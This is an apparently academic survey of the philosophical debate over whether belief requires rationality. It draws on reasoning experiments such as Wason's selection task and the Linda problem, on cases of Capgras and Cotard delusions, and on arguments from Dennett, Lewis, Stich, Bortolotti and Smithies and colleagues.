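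Cherniak gave up the ideal because minds are finite. Suppose that someone's beliefs are all built out of *n* simple claims, each of which could be true or false whatever the others are. We can test whether the beliefs are consistent by writing a truth table, with one line for each combination of true and false, and looking for a line on which all the beliefs come out true. The table has 2ⁿ lines, so ten claims need 1,024 lines, twenty need more than a million, and 138 need about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak later imagined a machine that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even that machine would need longer than the universe has existed to check 138 claims, and everyone has far more than 138 beliefs.

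The number of lines in a truth table exaggerates the difficulty, because there are faster methods. But truth tables cover only claims joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that once claims contain "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can determine, for every set of claims, whether it is consistent. These results concern checking for consistency, and someone with few beliefs might be consistent by luck, without checking. An ideal reasoner, however, would have to stay consistent while learning new things every minute, and would also have to believe the infinitely many consequences of what it had learned, which no finite mind can do.

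### The selection task and Linda the bank teller

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. In one version, four cards show A, B, 1 and 2, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they have to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 1 on the other. The answer is A and 2, because the A might have a number other than 1 on its back, and the 2 might have an A. Turning over the 1 doesn't help, because the rule allows other letters to have a 1. Most people choose A alone, or A and 1.

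Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird gave 128 university students an equivalent problem about circles on half-hidden cards, and only five got it right. The experimenters then uncovered a card that some students had thought irrelevant, and it disproved the rule. Many of these students agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they had not needed to see the card.

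People do much better when the rule is familiar. In one experiment, 22 of 24 people correctly chose which envelopes to turn over to check the rule "if an envelope is sealed, it has a fivepenny stamp." The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think we are good at rules like this because the human mind evolved a special ability to catch cheats.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested judgments of probability with a description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable. When they gave 142 students only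 these two options, 85% chose the second. They proposed that people judge such probabilities by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

Someone who thinks a conjunction more likely than one of its parts is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose he thinks it 10% likely that Linda is a bank teller and 30% likely that she is a feminist bank teller. He will sell a ticket that pays $1 if she is a bank teller for 10 cents, and buy one that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller for 30 cents. He is now 20 cents down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, he collects a dollar and pays one out, so he stays 20 cents down. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, he pays out a dollar and collects nothing, so he loses $1.20. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays and he loses 20 cents.

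Some experiments of this kind don't show that any individual contradicted themselves. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, one group judged how likely it was that a person described to them was a lawyer, and a different group judged how likely it was that he was a Republican lawyer. The second estimate could be higher. That is evidence about how people judge likelihood, but no participant had to hold both opinions. The Linda question is better evidence of inconsistency because each student compared the two options directly.

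Other psychologists found that people keep beliefs after losing their reasons for them. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told some that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly. Afterwards the experimenters admitted that they had decided on this feedback in advance, and showed each participant the sheet assigning them to the success or failure group. Participants in the success group still rated their own ability much higher than those in the failure group rated theirs.

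Smithies and colleagues call the selection task and Linda results extremely robust, with many replications. Psychologists disagree more about what the mistakes mean. People do better on probability problems that ask about frequencies, such as how many out of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers. Ludwig suggests that some participants in the selection task take the rule to mean more than it literally states. If a card sharp tells you that a card with a certain mark on the back is an ace, you will assume that all the aces have the mark, because otherwise the tip would be of little use. Someone who understood Wason's rule this way would have a good reason to turn over the 1. But they would also have a good reason to turn over the 2, which most people don't do.

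### Do such mistakes refute the constraint?

Stich used the experiments against Dennett. If only an ideally rational system has beliefs, someone who reasons badly has none. To infer is to form new beliefs from old ones, so such a person does not infer either. No experiment could then show that people infer irrationally, because anyone who failed the test would not have been inferring. Stich thought this plainly wrong. Wason's students understood the problem, believed that they had to see certain cards, and defended that belief with some vigour.

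Dennett had argued that there is no stable way to describe someone who claims to believe contradictory things. We can either insist that he is rational and refuse to take him at his word, or credit him with beliefs that no rational system would have. In the reprinted essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) replies with everyday examples. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change for a quarter, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or is out to steal two cents. We understand such descriptions easily, and we would have trouble excusing, blaming or teaching anyone without them.

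Dennett also expected evolution to keep the gap between real believers and ideal ones small, because creatures with mostly true beliefs should survive better. Stich's counterexample comes from experiments by John Garcia, who gave rats food with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that flavour afterwards, and other laboratories found that they did so even when the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. Stich guesses that most illnesses in wild rats have nothing to do with what they last ate. If so, a rat that "concludes" that the food was to blame is usually wrong. But a rat loses little by avoiding a dozen harmless foods, and eating one poisonous food may kill it. An aversion may not be a belief, but natural selection could still favour a way of forming beliefs that is wrong most of the time, as long as it is right when a mistake would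 be dangerous.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen offered a different defence in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen 2012, first published in 1981). He distinguished people's competence, their underlying ability to reason, from their performance on a particular occasion, as linguists do with language. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and ends it ungrammatically still knows the grammar of their language. Cohen held that mistakes in reasoning are always failures of performance too, with causes such as inattention and poor memory.

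He argued that people's competence at reasoning could not be at fault. Philosophers work out what good reasoning is by collecting people's intuitions about whether particular conclusions follow, then looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. A psychologist describing people's competence would apply the same method to the same intuitions and arrive at the same principles. People's competence must therefore match the standard of good reasoning.

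Stich replied that Cohen had assumed everyone has the same reasoning competence. French and English speakers have different linguistic competences, but this causes no difficulty because nobody asks which language is correct. If people differ in how they are disposed to reason, however, we have to ask whose intuitions set the standard. If each person's own intuitions set it, a bad inference is correct for anyone who finds it natural. If the majority's intuitions set it, a bad inference becomes correct once most people find it natural.

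The evidence gives Cohen some support. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, reports that people are bad at producing logical conclusions but rather good at recognizing them, and suggests that they often start from an incomplete picture of the problem. Ludwig, too, says that participants in the selection task understand their mistake when someone explains it. Inattention is a less plausible explanation for the answers of students who watched a card disprove the rule and still maintained that the card had not mattered. According to Smithies and colleagues, no current research programme in the psychology of reasoning that uses logic and probability theory as its standard holds that human competence fully meets that standard.

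Smithies and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the experiments refute only a constraint that demands perfect rationality, which hardly anyone has defended. Even Kahneman and Tversky, who were pessimistic about human reasoning, thought that our rules of thumb often give sensible answers. A student who fails the selection task still works out from the rule that she has to turn over the A. *Rationality and Psychological Explanation* (1985) adds that norms of rationality limit which beliefs we can ascribe to people but leave open what mechanisms produce them. Evidence that people judge Linda by resemblance therefore need not show that they fall short of what belief requires. The conclusion Smithies and colleagues reach seems right, but it helps Lewis and Cherniak only if their lower standards are definite enough to be worth defending.

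### Where could the threshold be?

Lewis answered that people must be rational enough for us to explain and predict what they do using everyday folk psychology. Smithies and colleagues point out a difficulty. The experiments surprised people, which suggests that folk psychology overestimates how well we reason. Lewis could not simply correct the theory to fit the results, because on his view it defines "belief", and we all know what "belief" means without learning about psychology experiments. "Esoteric findings that go beyond common sense must be kept out," he wrote. So if our reasoning does not match the theory, it seems that we have no beliefs.

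Lewis could reply that our states can count as beliefs if they come near enough to the role that folk psychology describes, just as "gluon" might still refer to something if particle physics were slightly wrong about gluons. But folk psychology already allows for imperfect reasoning, so this reply adds a second allowance, and we need to know how much of a mismatch is too much. If the answer is "more than psychologists ever find in people", Lewis has set the threshold by the worst reasoning found in people, and we learn nothing about them from the fact that they all meet it. Something other than a person might still fail to meet it, but we would have no reason to think that the threshold was in the right place.

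Dennett objected to any such lowering of the standard. He compared it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game is legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. Suppose the average game in some population of poor players contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would still say that these people are playing chess and breaking its rules, not that they are playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. Likewise, people who fail to believe what follows from their beliefs have made a mistake that no rule of belief permits.

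That is a good reason to distinguish the standard of good reasoning from how people actually reason. But Dennett's poor players sometimes break the rules of chess and are still playing it, because most of their moves are legal. Two toddlers pushing the pieces around the board are not playing chess. So we can judge a believer's reasoning against a standard of perfection, even though much less is enough to make someone a believer. The chess example doesn't establish how much rationality belief requires, but it shows that playing can differ from not playing without a precise boundary between them.

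Cherniak's standard excludes a parrot that squawks "It's raining" whenever it rains and never does or concludes anything as a result. Taken literally, it would also admit a creature that drew one sensible conclusion a year, so the "some" in the standard has to mean something like "enough". Cherniak also denied that there is any particular inference every believer must be able to make. He imagined people who find our difficult inferences easy and our easy ones difficult. Ludwig doubts that this makes sense. To find it easy to prove a hard theorem about numbers, these people would need the concept of a number, and we would not credit them with that concept if they could not follow the simplest reasoning about numbers.

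If Ludwig is right, anyone who has a concept must recognize a few inferences that come with it, and we can identify those inferences without first testing how well people reason. For example, someone who understands "and" has to see that if it is cold and wet, it is wet. Most of the students in the Linda experiment got the probability of an "and" claim wrong, but nobody thinks that they don't understand "and". Presumably they would all agree that if Linda is a feminist bank teller, she is a bank teller. So such a requirement could demand only that people recognize the inference when it is put to them plainly, not that they rely on it whenever it is relevant.

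It is even less clear that a believer has to be consistent. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, describes an imaginary city whose inhabitants think it morally right to believe whatever anyone tells them. Mischievous tourists exploit this, and the inhabitants soon hold many contradictory beliefs. They say they expect no rain but take their raincoats. They argue passionately that meat is murder, then eat steak tartare with the visitors. O'Brien argues that we can still understand them, because we know how they came by their beliefs and which belief they are acting on at any time. But if they took raincoats when they expected sunshine and wanted to get wet, knowing their moral code would not help us understand them. The example is therefore a better argument against requiring consistency than against requiring that beliefs and actions make some sense together.

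Stich proposed to do without a standard of rationality altogether. In his view, when we ascribe a belief to someone, we say that they are in a state similar to one we could be in ourselves, so we find it hard to ascribe beliefs to people who reason very differently from us. He illustrated this with two employees at a factory that exploded. Oscar, an engineer, had data that logically implied there was danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto had memorized the instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashed. Otto says he remembered the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light flash, but it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed. We accept Oscar's excuse because we would have done the same, but we don't accept Otto's, and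 we start to wonder whether he was asleep or wanted the place to blow up.

Most of us would have chosen the wrong cards too, which on Stich's proposal is why nobody concludes from the experiments that the participants have no beliefs. The proposal also excludes some creatures, including some rational ones. A being that saw every consequence of its beliefs at once would reason so differently from us that, by Stich's measure, we would struggle to say what it believed, whereas Dennett would have counted it as the perfect believer. But the proposal is about when we are comfortable ascribing beliefs, so a creature might be too unlike us for that and still have beliefs.

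Wason's and Tversky's experiments could not have shown the minimum rationality that belief requires. As Ludwig points out, an experimenter can mark an answer wrong only by assuming that the participant understood the question, wanted to answer it and chose her answer because of what she believed. If none of this were true of someone doing Wason's selection task, her choice of cards would not be an answer.

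## Do delusions show that belief can do without a rational background?

Most people make the mistakes that Wason and Tversky studied, and many see their error once someone explains it. Delusions are rarer and much harder to correct. If people with delusions really believe what they say, they might have beliefs without the largely rational outlook that Davidson thought every believer needs. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti has argued since 2005 that they do.

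### Capgras and Cotard patients

Someone with the Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a spouse or relative. Don, in Rose and colleagues' story, is invented, but Vilatta (2017), in *Un enfoque davidsoniano de los delirios*, retells the real case of DS, a Brazilian man who fractured his skull in a road accident. About a year later his parents took him to a doctor because he said they were both impostors. He had no signs of dementia. He agreed that the man with him looked exactly like his father, and thought him a good man. When the doctor asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS found it surprising too, and suggested that his father had hired the man to look after him and given him money for the bills.

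DS's father then tried to trick him by walking into his room and announcing that he was the real father and had sent the impostor back to China. DS accepted this for a while and told the doctor that the other man had looked very much like his father but was gone. A few weeks later, DS said that the impostor had come back.

People with the Cotard delusion say that they are dead, or that they have no body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) describes LU, a patient who insisted that she had died two weeks earlier, around the time she went into hospital. She was tearful, and anxious to find out whether the hospital was heaven. She did not know how she had died, but thought it might have been from the flu. Smithies and colleagues mention another patient, who was visiting South Africa and reasoned that this must be hell, since it was hot and the patient was dead.

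Patients differ widely in how far they act on what they say. Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, contrasts Capgras patients who become violent towards the supposed impostor with a man who is friendly to his wife's supposed impostor, even flirts with her, and does nothing to get his real wife back. Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, adds that Capgras patients do not call the police about the intruder. Some Cotard patients, however, stop eating and washing. Another patient, who thought he had a second head belonging to his wife's gynaecologist, attacked it with an axe and then a gun, and ended up in hospital with gunshot wounds.

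Psychiatrists use the term "double bookkeeping" for patients who profess a delusion while living by the ordinary facts. Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, gives the example of a man who said CIA agents had surrounded his hospital and were waiting to kill him, but then went out to buy an ice cream from a kiosk. A century ago the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described patients who called themselves the emperor and the pope yet helped manure the fields.

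### Bortolotti's case against Davidson

Davidson accepted that people can have irrational beliefs, but only against a background of thought and action that mostly makes sense. In *Delusions and the Background of Rationality*, Bortolotti (2005) replied that some people with delusions fail Davidson's own tests for this background, although they seem to be genuine believers and we can explain their behaviour by what they believe.

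Vilatta illustrates the point about explanation with a patient, BC, who thought someone was watching her at home with high-tech devices. BC paid £300 to have them found and removed. Her evidence was that she heard people at work and on public transport repeating her private conversations. She also thought the police weren't interested, so she enrolled on a detective course. All of this makes sense if she believed she was under surveillance, and very little of it does otherwise.

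Bortolotti finds in Davidson the condition that a believer must be disposed to correct a lapse of rationality when someone points it out, and she uses it to argue that the background is missing. She compares two invented people, Julia, who commits the fallacy of the Linda experiment, and Mike, who has the Capgras delusion. Each seems to go wrong on only one subject. But Julia would change her mind if a teacher explained the mistake, whereas Mike would go on thinking that his wife was an impostor whatever his therapist said. Bortolotti concludes that Julia has a rational background and Mike does not. She thinks that calling Mike largely rational because he reasons well about other things would make the requirement of a rational background trivial and hide the difference between people who can recover from a lapse and people who can't.

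That difference is less sharp than the example suggests. Some of Wason's students went on defending their mistake after the experimenters exposed it, and nobody doubts that they had beliefs. Some patients do recover. In her 2011 paper, Bortolotti cites emerging evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy, together with medication, helps people to doubt their delusions. She also quotes a patient who worked out a four-step system to "question, recognize, counterargue, and replace delusions". She now says that giving up a delusion is unlikely and arduous rather than impossible. This makes delusions look more like beliefs. It also weakens her 2005 argument, because Mike's inability to recover was her reason for saying that he had no rational background.

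### Three standards of rationality

Bortolotti's book *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) relies less on recovery. She distinguishes three standards of rationality, which Smithies and colleagues quote. A belief is procedurally rational if it is well integrated with the person's other beliefs and attitudes, and epistemically rational if the available evidence supports it and it responds to that evidence. A person is agentially rational if she can give good reasons for her belief and acts in ways that are consistent with it and can be explained by it.

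Delusions can fail on all three counts, though few fail completely. One woman's beliefs were poorly integrated: she said in a single interview that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. DS's were better integrated, since his theory about the hired carer fitted what he knew about why people take jobs. On evidence, Porcher repeats the philosopher John Campbell's example of a patient who saw some empty marble tables in a café and concluded that the world was about to end. DS did respond to what his father told him, but only to a story that assumed the impostor was real. BC acted on her delusion and offered reasons for it, though not good ones, while the man who went out for an ice cream did not act on his.

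Bortolotti argues that ordinary beliefs fail the same standards of rationality that delusions do. People keep their superstitions and prejudices despite the evidence, and a researcher may dismiss evidence against her own theory that she would accept against a rival's. If such failures meant that delusions weren't beliefs, these ordinary attitudes wouldn't be beliefs either. Bortolotti therefore accuses her opponents of a double standard, and places delusions at the very irrational end of a continuum that includes ordinary beliefs.

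### Three claims that cannot all be true

Smithies and colleagues set out the dispute as three claims, at least one of which has to go:

- Delusions are beliefs.
- If delusions are beliefs, they fail to meet even a minimal standard of rationality.
- All beliefs are at least minimally rational.

Bortolotti gives up the claim that all beliefs are minimally rational. Gregory Currie and Keith Frankish deny that delusions are beliefs, or at least that all of them are. Defenders of minimal rationality can accept that delusions are beliefs and still hold that all beliefs are minimally rational, by denying that delusions are as irrational as they look.

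Currie and his co-author Ian Ravenscroft hold that a delusion is something the patient imagines and mistakes for a belief. We can imagine things without acting on them or making them fit our beliefs, so this would explain the trip to the ice cream kiosk. Frankish suggests that some delusions are "acceptances", meaning policies of treating a claim as a premise. A lawyer at work, for example, reasons as if her client is innocent, whether or not she believes it. The psychiatrist Germán Berrios went further and called delusions "empty speech acts" that are not about anything. But if LU's words had meant nothing, it would be hard to explain why she wanted to know whether she was in heaven after saying that she was dead.

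Bortolotti replies to Currie that imagining something doesn't usually change a person's life. A film about aliens can frighten us, but the fear fades when the film ends. People with delusions of persecution, however, move house again and again, change jobs, and break off contact with their families to protect them. When patients fail to act on their delusions, she attributes this to conditions that often accompany delusions, such as depression, conflicting attitudes and loss of motivation.

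Dutta finds this plausible but not decisive. Loss of motivation could explain why a man who believes he is the pope does nothing about it, but not why such a man would manure a field. Dutta still thinks that delusions are beliefs, and revises the theory of belief to accommodate them. People sometimes believe things for comfort or for other emotional and practical reasons, and we should not expect such beliefs to respond readily to evidence. Dutta also divides beliefs into an explicit and an implicit compartment. The man at the kiosk could then believe explicitly that killers were waiting outside, while acting on an implicit belief that it was safe to go out.

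This fits the case, but it makes it harder to say how a belief differs from an imagining. If no patient ever acted on a delusion, there would be little reason to prefer Dutta's theory to Currie's. The best evidence that delusions can be beliefs therefore comes from patients like BC. To explain BC's conduct, Currie would have to say that an imagining caused almost everything a belief would have.

Ritunnano (2026) and her colleagues studied ten young adults in the UK who had had a first episode of psychosis, and traced their delusions to their emotions, their bodily experience and the language they used. The University of Birmingham's *Psychosis patients ‘living in metaphor’* describes such people as "living out" a deeply held emotion. This fits Dutta's suggestion that evidence does not motivate delusions. But we cannot tell from a delusion's origin whether it is a belief, because, as Bortolotti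 points out, something could start as an imagining and become a belief.

### How irrational are the patients?

The psychologist Brendan Maher thought delusions were reasonable responses to very strange experiences. Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that Capgras patients recognize a familiar face but do not have the emotional response that normally comes with it. A patient's wife, for example, might look right to him but feel like a stranger. Max Coltheart and colleagues argued that the hypothesis that she is an impostor explains this experience so well that its explanatory power can outweigh its implausibility.

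Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change a person's credences, lets us check this. We multiply the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a man starts out thinking it a million to one against that an impostor has replaced his wife, and that he would be a thousand times likelier to have the strange feeling with an impostor than with her. The odds become

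(1 / 1,000,000) × 1,000 = 1 / 1,000.

The odds are still a thousand to one that she is his wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Ryan McKay, who holds that adopting the delusion would be fully rational only if the person had already thought it quite likely. He thinks these patients give too much weight to how well an idea fits their experience and too little to how likely it was beforehand. Smithies and colleagues add that there are much better explanations of the strange feeling, such as a brain injury. Some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack the emotional response to familiar faces but do not develop the delusion.

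So the experience alone is not enough, and many researchers add a second factor, a problem in how the person evaluates ideas. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* (2026) supports a link of this kind. Of the factors measured, only difficulty in updating beliefs went with stronger conviction in a delusion. This difficulty included both using new evidence poorly and switching answers too often in a test of jumping to conclusions, so people who have it are not simply rigid. The result is a correlation and doesn't show whether poor updating causes the conviction.

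Vilatta defends Davidson without claiming that delusions are fully rational. She argues that evidence that would persuade us carries less weight for a Capgras patient, who seems to see a familiar face with an unfamiliar mind behind it. A good impostor would look just like the patient's father, so the resemblance doesn't count against the delusion. Even if the patient fails to revise this belief, Davidson never required people to be able to revise all their beliefs. He explained everyday irrationality by supposing that a mind has partly separate compartments, and Vilatta thinks a delusion can occupy one while the rest of the person's thinking remains rational.

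DS's conversations support Vilatta's claim. He had to know what fathers, wages and bills are to suppose that his father had hired a carer. When he heard that the impostor was in China, he concluded that the man who had brought him to the doctor was someone else. DS was far less incoherent than Ludwig's imaginary woman with the gun in the drawer eventually became. But Vilatta limits her claim to delusions about a single theme, and some delusions spread. Bortolotti mentions people who first suspect that their spouse is a replica and end up thinking that everyone in their village is one.

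Campbell protects Davidson's view in another way. He proposes, as Ohlhorst explains in *Rationalism*, that a delusion is a framework commitment, which a person takes for granted in all their other thinking, as most of us take it for granted that we have bodies. Such a commitment affects what the person's words mean. When a Cotard patient says "I am dead", it no longer follows that the patient has stopped breathing, so the patient is not contradicting the obvious facts. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie object that we seem to know perfectly well what a Capgras patient believes, namely that an impostor has replaced his wife. They also point out that patients often admit their story would sound absurd coming from anyone else. Ohlhorst replies that the commitment may be only about the patient, as the one dead person who still walks and talks. But then "dead" keeps most of its usual meaning, as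 LU's question about heaven suggests it did for her, and a change of meaning cannot remove much of the irrationality.

### Do Bortolotti's own tests require rationality?

If rationality does not make a state a belief, Bortolotti must say what does. In her book she requires beliefs to be related to the person's other beliefs and attitudes, to be sensitive to the available evidence, and to show in behaviour. In 2011 she emphasized endorsement, which means reporting a claim with conviction, giving reasons for it and acting on it in the relevant circumstances. She allows that a delusion that meets these conditions for endorsement poorly may be a borderline case of belief, and Schwitzgebel takes this possibility much further.

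Smithies and colleagues object that these tests themselves rely on rationality. Suppose that whenever Mike thought about the impostor, he sneezed and started to believe that it was Tuesday. His delusion would then affect both his behaviour and his other beliefs, but not in a way that helped to show that he believed it. To rule this out, Bortolotti must require the effects to make some sense given what the delusion is about, which is already a minimal standard of rationality. Her claim that delusions lie on a continuum with ordinary beliefs adds to the problem. If the standard for belief is so high that delusions fail it, many ordinary beliefs fail it too, and we don't need delusions to refute it. If it is low enough for superstitions and prejudices to pass, most delusions probably pass as well.

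The objection succeeds against her broadest conclusion, that belief requires no rationality at all. She is still right that believers need not correct their mistakes when someone points them out. A defender of Davidson who required them to do so would have to deny that a great many people have beliefs.

Some philosophers look for a weaker link between belief and evidence. Carolina Flores argues that people with delusions have the capacity to respond to evidence even when strong bodily experiences or motives stop them from using it, just as someone who can run ten kilometres in forty minutes still has that ability when tired. Ganapini, in *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, replies that severe depression can damage the capacity itself, yet the depressed person still believes that nobody loves him. The capacity also doesn't distinguish beliefs from imaginings, since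 a child who pretends that a banana is a phone can go back to treating it as a banana when the game is over.

On Ganapini's own minimum, a state is a belief only if noticing that it conflicts with their other attitudes makes the person uncomfortable and leads them to try to resolve the conflict, however badly. DS's story about the hired carer would count as such an attempt, since it explained why a stranger was behaving like a father. But Bayne and Pacherie, whom Porcher quotes, report that deluded patients often "show little interest in resolving apparent contradictions". If the woman who said that her husband was both dead and in hospital saw the conflict and didn't mind it, Ganapini would have to deny that she believed both things.

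A defender of minimal rationality can accept that verdict about her and still credit her with many other beliefs, about hospitals, husbands and what day it is. Every patient described here makes sense on some subjects, so none is a clear case of a believer without any rational background. Smithies and colleagues therefore imagine a patient with "super-Capgras" delusion, who feels certain that an impostor has replaced his relative, although this certainty plays no sensible part in anything he thinks, says or does.

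## Could there be beliefs with no rationality at all?

Smithies and colleagues accept that real delusions meet a low enough standard of rationality. They reject the rationality constraint anyway, because they think we can imagine believers who meet no standard at all. Their Continuity Argument starts with real Capgras patients and changes the case a little at a time.

Most people accept that a patient who lives contentedly with the supposed impostor still believes what he says. His case would be doubtful if a state counted as a belief only when it had enough of the usual causes and effects. Smithies and colleagues ask why his words should outweigh everything else he does, and answer that a sincere assertion shows that the speaker feels convinced. In their view, a person believes something if they are disposed to feel convinced of it whenever they consciously consider it.

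Smithies and colleagues next consider a super-Capgras patient. His conviction that an impostor has replaced someone close to him has no intelligible grounds, and it affects nothing else in his mind or does so only in bizarre ways, so an observer could not work out what he believed. But the conviction still seems plainly true to him whenever he considers it, and they conclude that he believes it.

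Smithies and colleagues adapt this idea from Lewis. Schwitzgebel's *Mad Belief?* (2011) opens with a passage in which Lewis imagines a "madman" whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain helps him concentrate on mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to get rid of it. If pain could lose its usual causes and effects and still be pain, Smithies and colleagues see no reason why conviction could not do the same.

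So far the patient may be sensible about everything except the impostor. In the last step, Smithies and colleagues extend the madness to all his beliefs, and then to every member of his species. They end with a Martian, the only one of his kind, who feels convinced of things just as we do, although none of his convictions plays even a minimally rational role in his life. If we can coherently conceive of him as a believer, it cannot be true by definition that believers are minimally rational. They leave open whether such a Martian is really possible.

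Someone might object that ascribing beliefs to the Martian would be pointless because it would not help us predict anything he did. Smithies and colleagues reply that we can understand rival theories about the origin of the universe even when we have no evidence to decide between them. They add that psychological predictions need not assume rationality. If a man's trousers fall down, we expect him to blush because people blush when embarrassed, not because blushing would be rational.

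### Judging the individual by the species

Lewis would have accepted that the mad patient could have beliefs, but not that the mad species could. He came to think that a man called Karl might believe himself a fool even if nothing about Karl alone supported that interpretation. It would be enough for Karl to be in the physical state that normally plays the role of this belief in others of his kind. On this communal version of the constraint, beliefs must play a rational role in the normal case, but individuals can be exceptions. A solitary mad Martian cannot be an exception, because there are no normal Martians to compare him with.

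Smithies and colleagues call this chauvinism, the philosopher Ned Block's term for a theory that implies that some beings lack mental states they actually have. Functionalists had made the same complaint about the theory that mental states are brain states, which implies that a Martian without neurons cannot feel pain. Lewis's theory allows us to ascribe pain to a Martian whose states do what ours do and to a human madman whose brain is like ours, but not to someone who resembles us only in how he feels.

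The communal version also makes what Karl believes depend on other people. Suppose that Karl has a double on another planet, with the same brain state and the same eccentric behaviour. In Karl's species that state normally plays the role of believing oneself a fool, but in his double's species it never does. Lewis would have to say that Karl believes himself a fool and that his double does not. He admitted that this was counterintuitive, but thought functionalists had to accept it if they wanted to allow for any exceptions.

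This is a serious problem for Lewis's theory of pain. The charge of chauvinism is weaker for belief, because a theory is chauvinistic only if it excludes beings that have beliefs. Someone who doubts that the Martian's feelings amount to beliefs can deny that Lewis has excluded any believers.

### Is feeling convinced enough?

Schwitzgebel denies that mad belief is conceivable. He asks us to try to imagine that a woman, Daiyu, believes that most pearls are white. She acquired this belief by watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds, and might lose it by putting daisies in her hair. She tells people that most pearls are black. If a friend wanted white jewellery to go with a dress, Daiyu would not suggest pearls. Instead, the supposed belief makes her flush on the left side of her body when she is on the telephone, and say "seventeen" whenever someone asks her to pick a number between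 one and twenty.

Schwitzgebel expects us to agree that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white. He concludes that a state is a belief only if it has belief-like effects in the person who has it, whatever its effects in the rest of her species. But he does not say that Daiyu ever feels convinced that most pearls are white, and she doesn't even say so to herself, so Smithies and colleagues could agree that she lacks the belief. A better test would be a woman who felt certain that pearls were white whenever she considered the question, yet told everyone that they were black. It is much less obvious that she would lack the belief.

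Schwitzgebel's broader argument applies to her too. He thinks the concept of belief matters because beliefs shape how people act, react and reason in general. He borrows Frank Ramsey's description of beliefs as maps by which we steer, and a certainty that guided nothing would fit that description poorly. Schwitzgebel requires only that a believer resemble normal believers, who make plenty of mistakes, so he does not regard this as a rationality constraint. But normal believers also take umbrellas when they expect rain and want to stay dry, so someone with no rationality at all could hardly resemble them. He agrees with Davidson and Dennett that we have to stop talking about beliefs, or accept that there is no definite answer, when a person's behaviour becomes chaotic enough.

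Both sides appeal to gradual change. Smithies and colleagues argue that any threshold of rationality for belief would be arbitrary if it counted every real patient as a believer but excluded the imaginary patients they describe. Schwitzgebel imagines a series of people between himself and Daiyu, finds no sharp line, and infers that some people in the middle neither clearly believe that pearls are white nor clearly fail to believe it. His inference is safer, because a man who loses his hair one strand at a time can end up bald even though no sharp line separates having hair from being bald. The Continuity Argument therefore depends much less on its small steps than on the claim that feeling convinced is enough for belief.

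Smithies and colleagues defend that claim by asking how we come to understand the word "belief". Lewis relied on a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which our ancestors spoke only of outward things and behaviour until some genius invented a theory of mental states. Lewis knew that this never happened, but he thought our words for mental states mean what they would mean if it had. Smithies and colleagues reply that we also know from introspection what it is like to feel convinced, and can know this without any theory of what such feelings do. They have to assume that this knowledge is enough to tell us what belief is. (If such feelings were also necessary for belief, a machine without consciousness could have no beliefs.)

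It is harder to explain why a feeling of conviction is about one thing rather than another. Pain need not be about anything, which may be why we can imagine it without its usual causes and effects, but a conviction has to be a conviction that something is true. Smithies and colleagues suggest that its content comes at least partly from how it feels, since being convinced that it is raining feels different from being convinced that it isn't. Causal links to the outside world might determine the rest of the content. Smithies and colleagues leave a full theory of content for another occasion.

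It is easier to attribute a belief about impostors to the super-Capgras patient than to the Martian. The patient still reasons normally about relatives and impostors on other occasions, so we have grounds for saying that he has these concepts and that his strange conviction involves them. We have no such grounds with the Martian. Suppose he feels sure that a visitor is an impostor, but would never draw any conclusion that distinguishes an impostor from a twin or a ghost. If Davidson was right that a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs, nothing makes this a feeling about impostors. A defender of the constraint could therefore accept an isolated mad belief and still deny that anyone could have only mad beliefs. To rule out this position, Smithies and colleagues would need a theory on which a belief's content doesn't depend on rational connections.

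### Belief as a psychological kind

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum and his colleagues reject the constraint because they think "belief" names a kind of mental state whose nature scientists have to discover. In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum compare belief to gold. People could pick out gold by its appearance long before chemists found out what it was, and our everyday idea of belief is similarly only a starting point. Porot and Mandelbaum define belief by the laws that cognitive scientists discover, a view called psychofunctionalism, whereas Lewis kept surprising discoveries out of the definition. If Porot and Mandelbaum are right, we cannot work out whether believers must be rational just by reflecting on what "belief" means.

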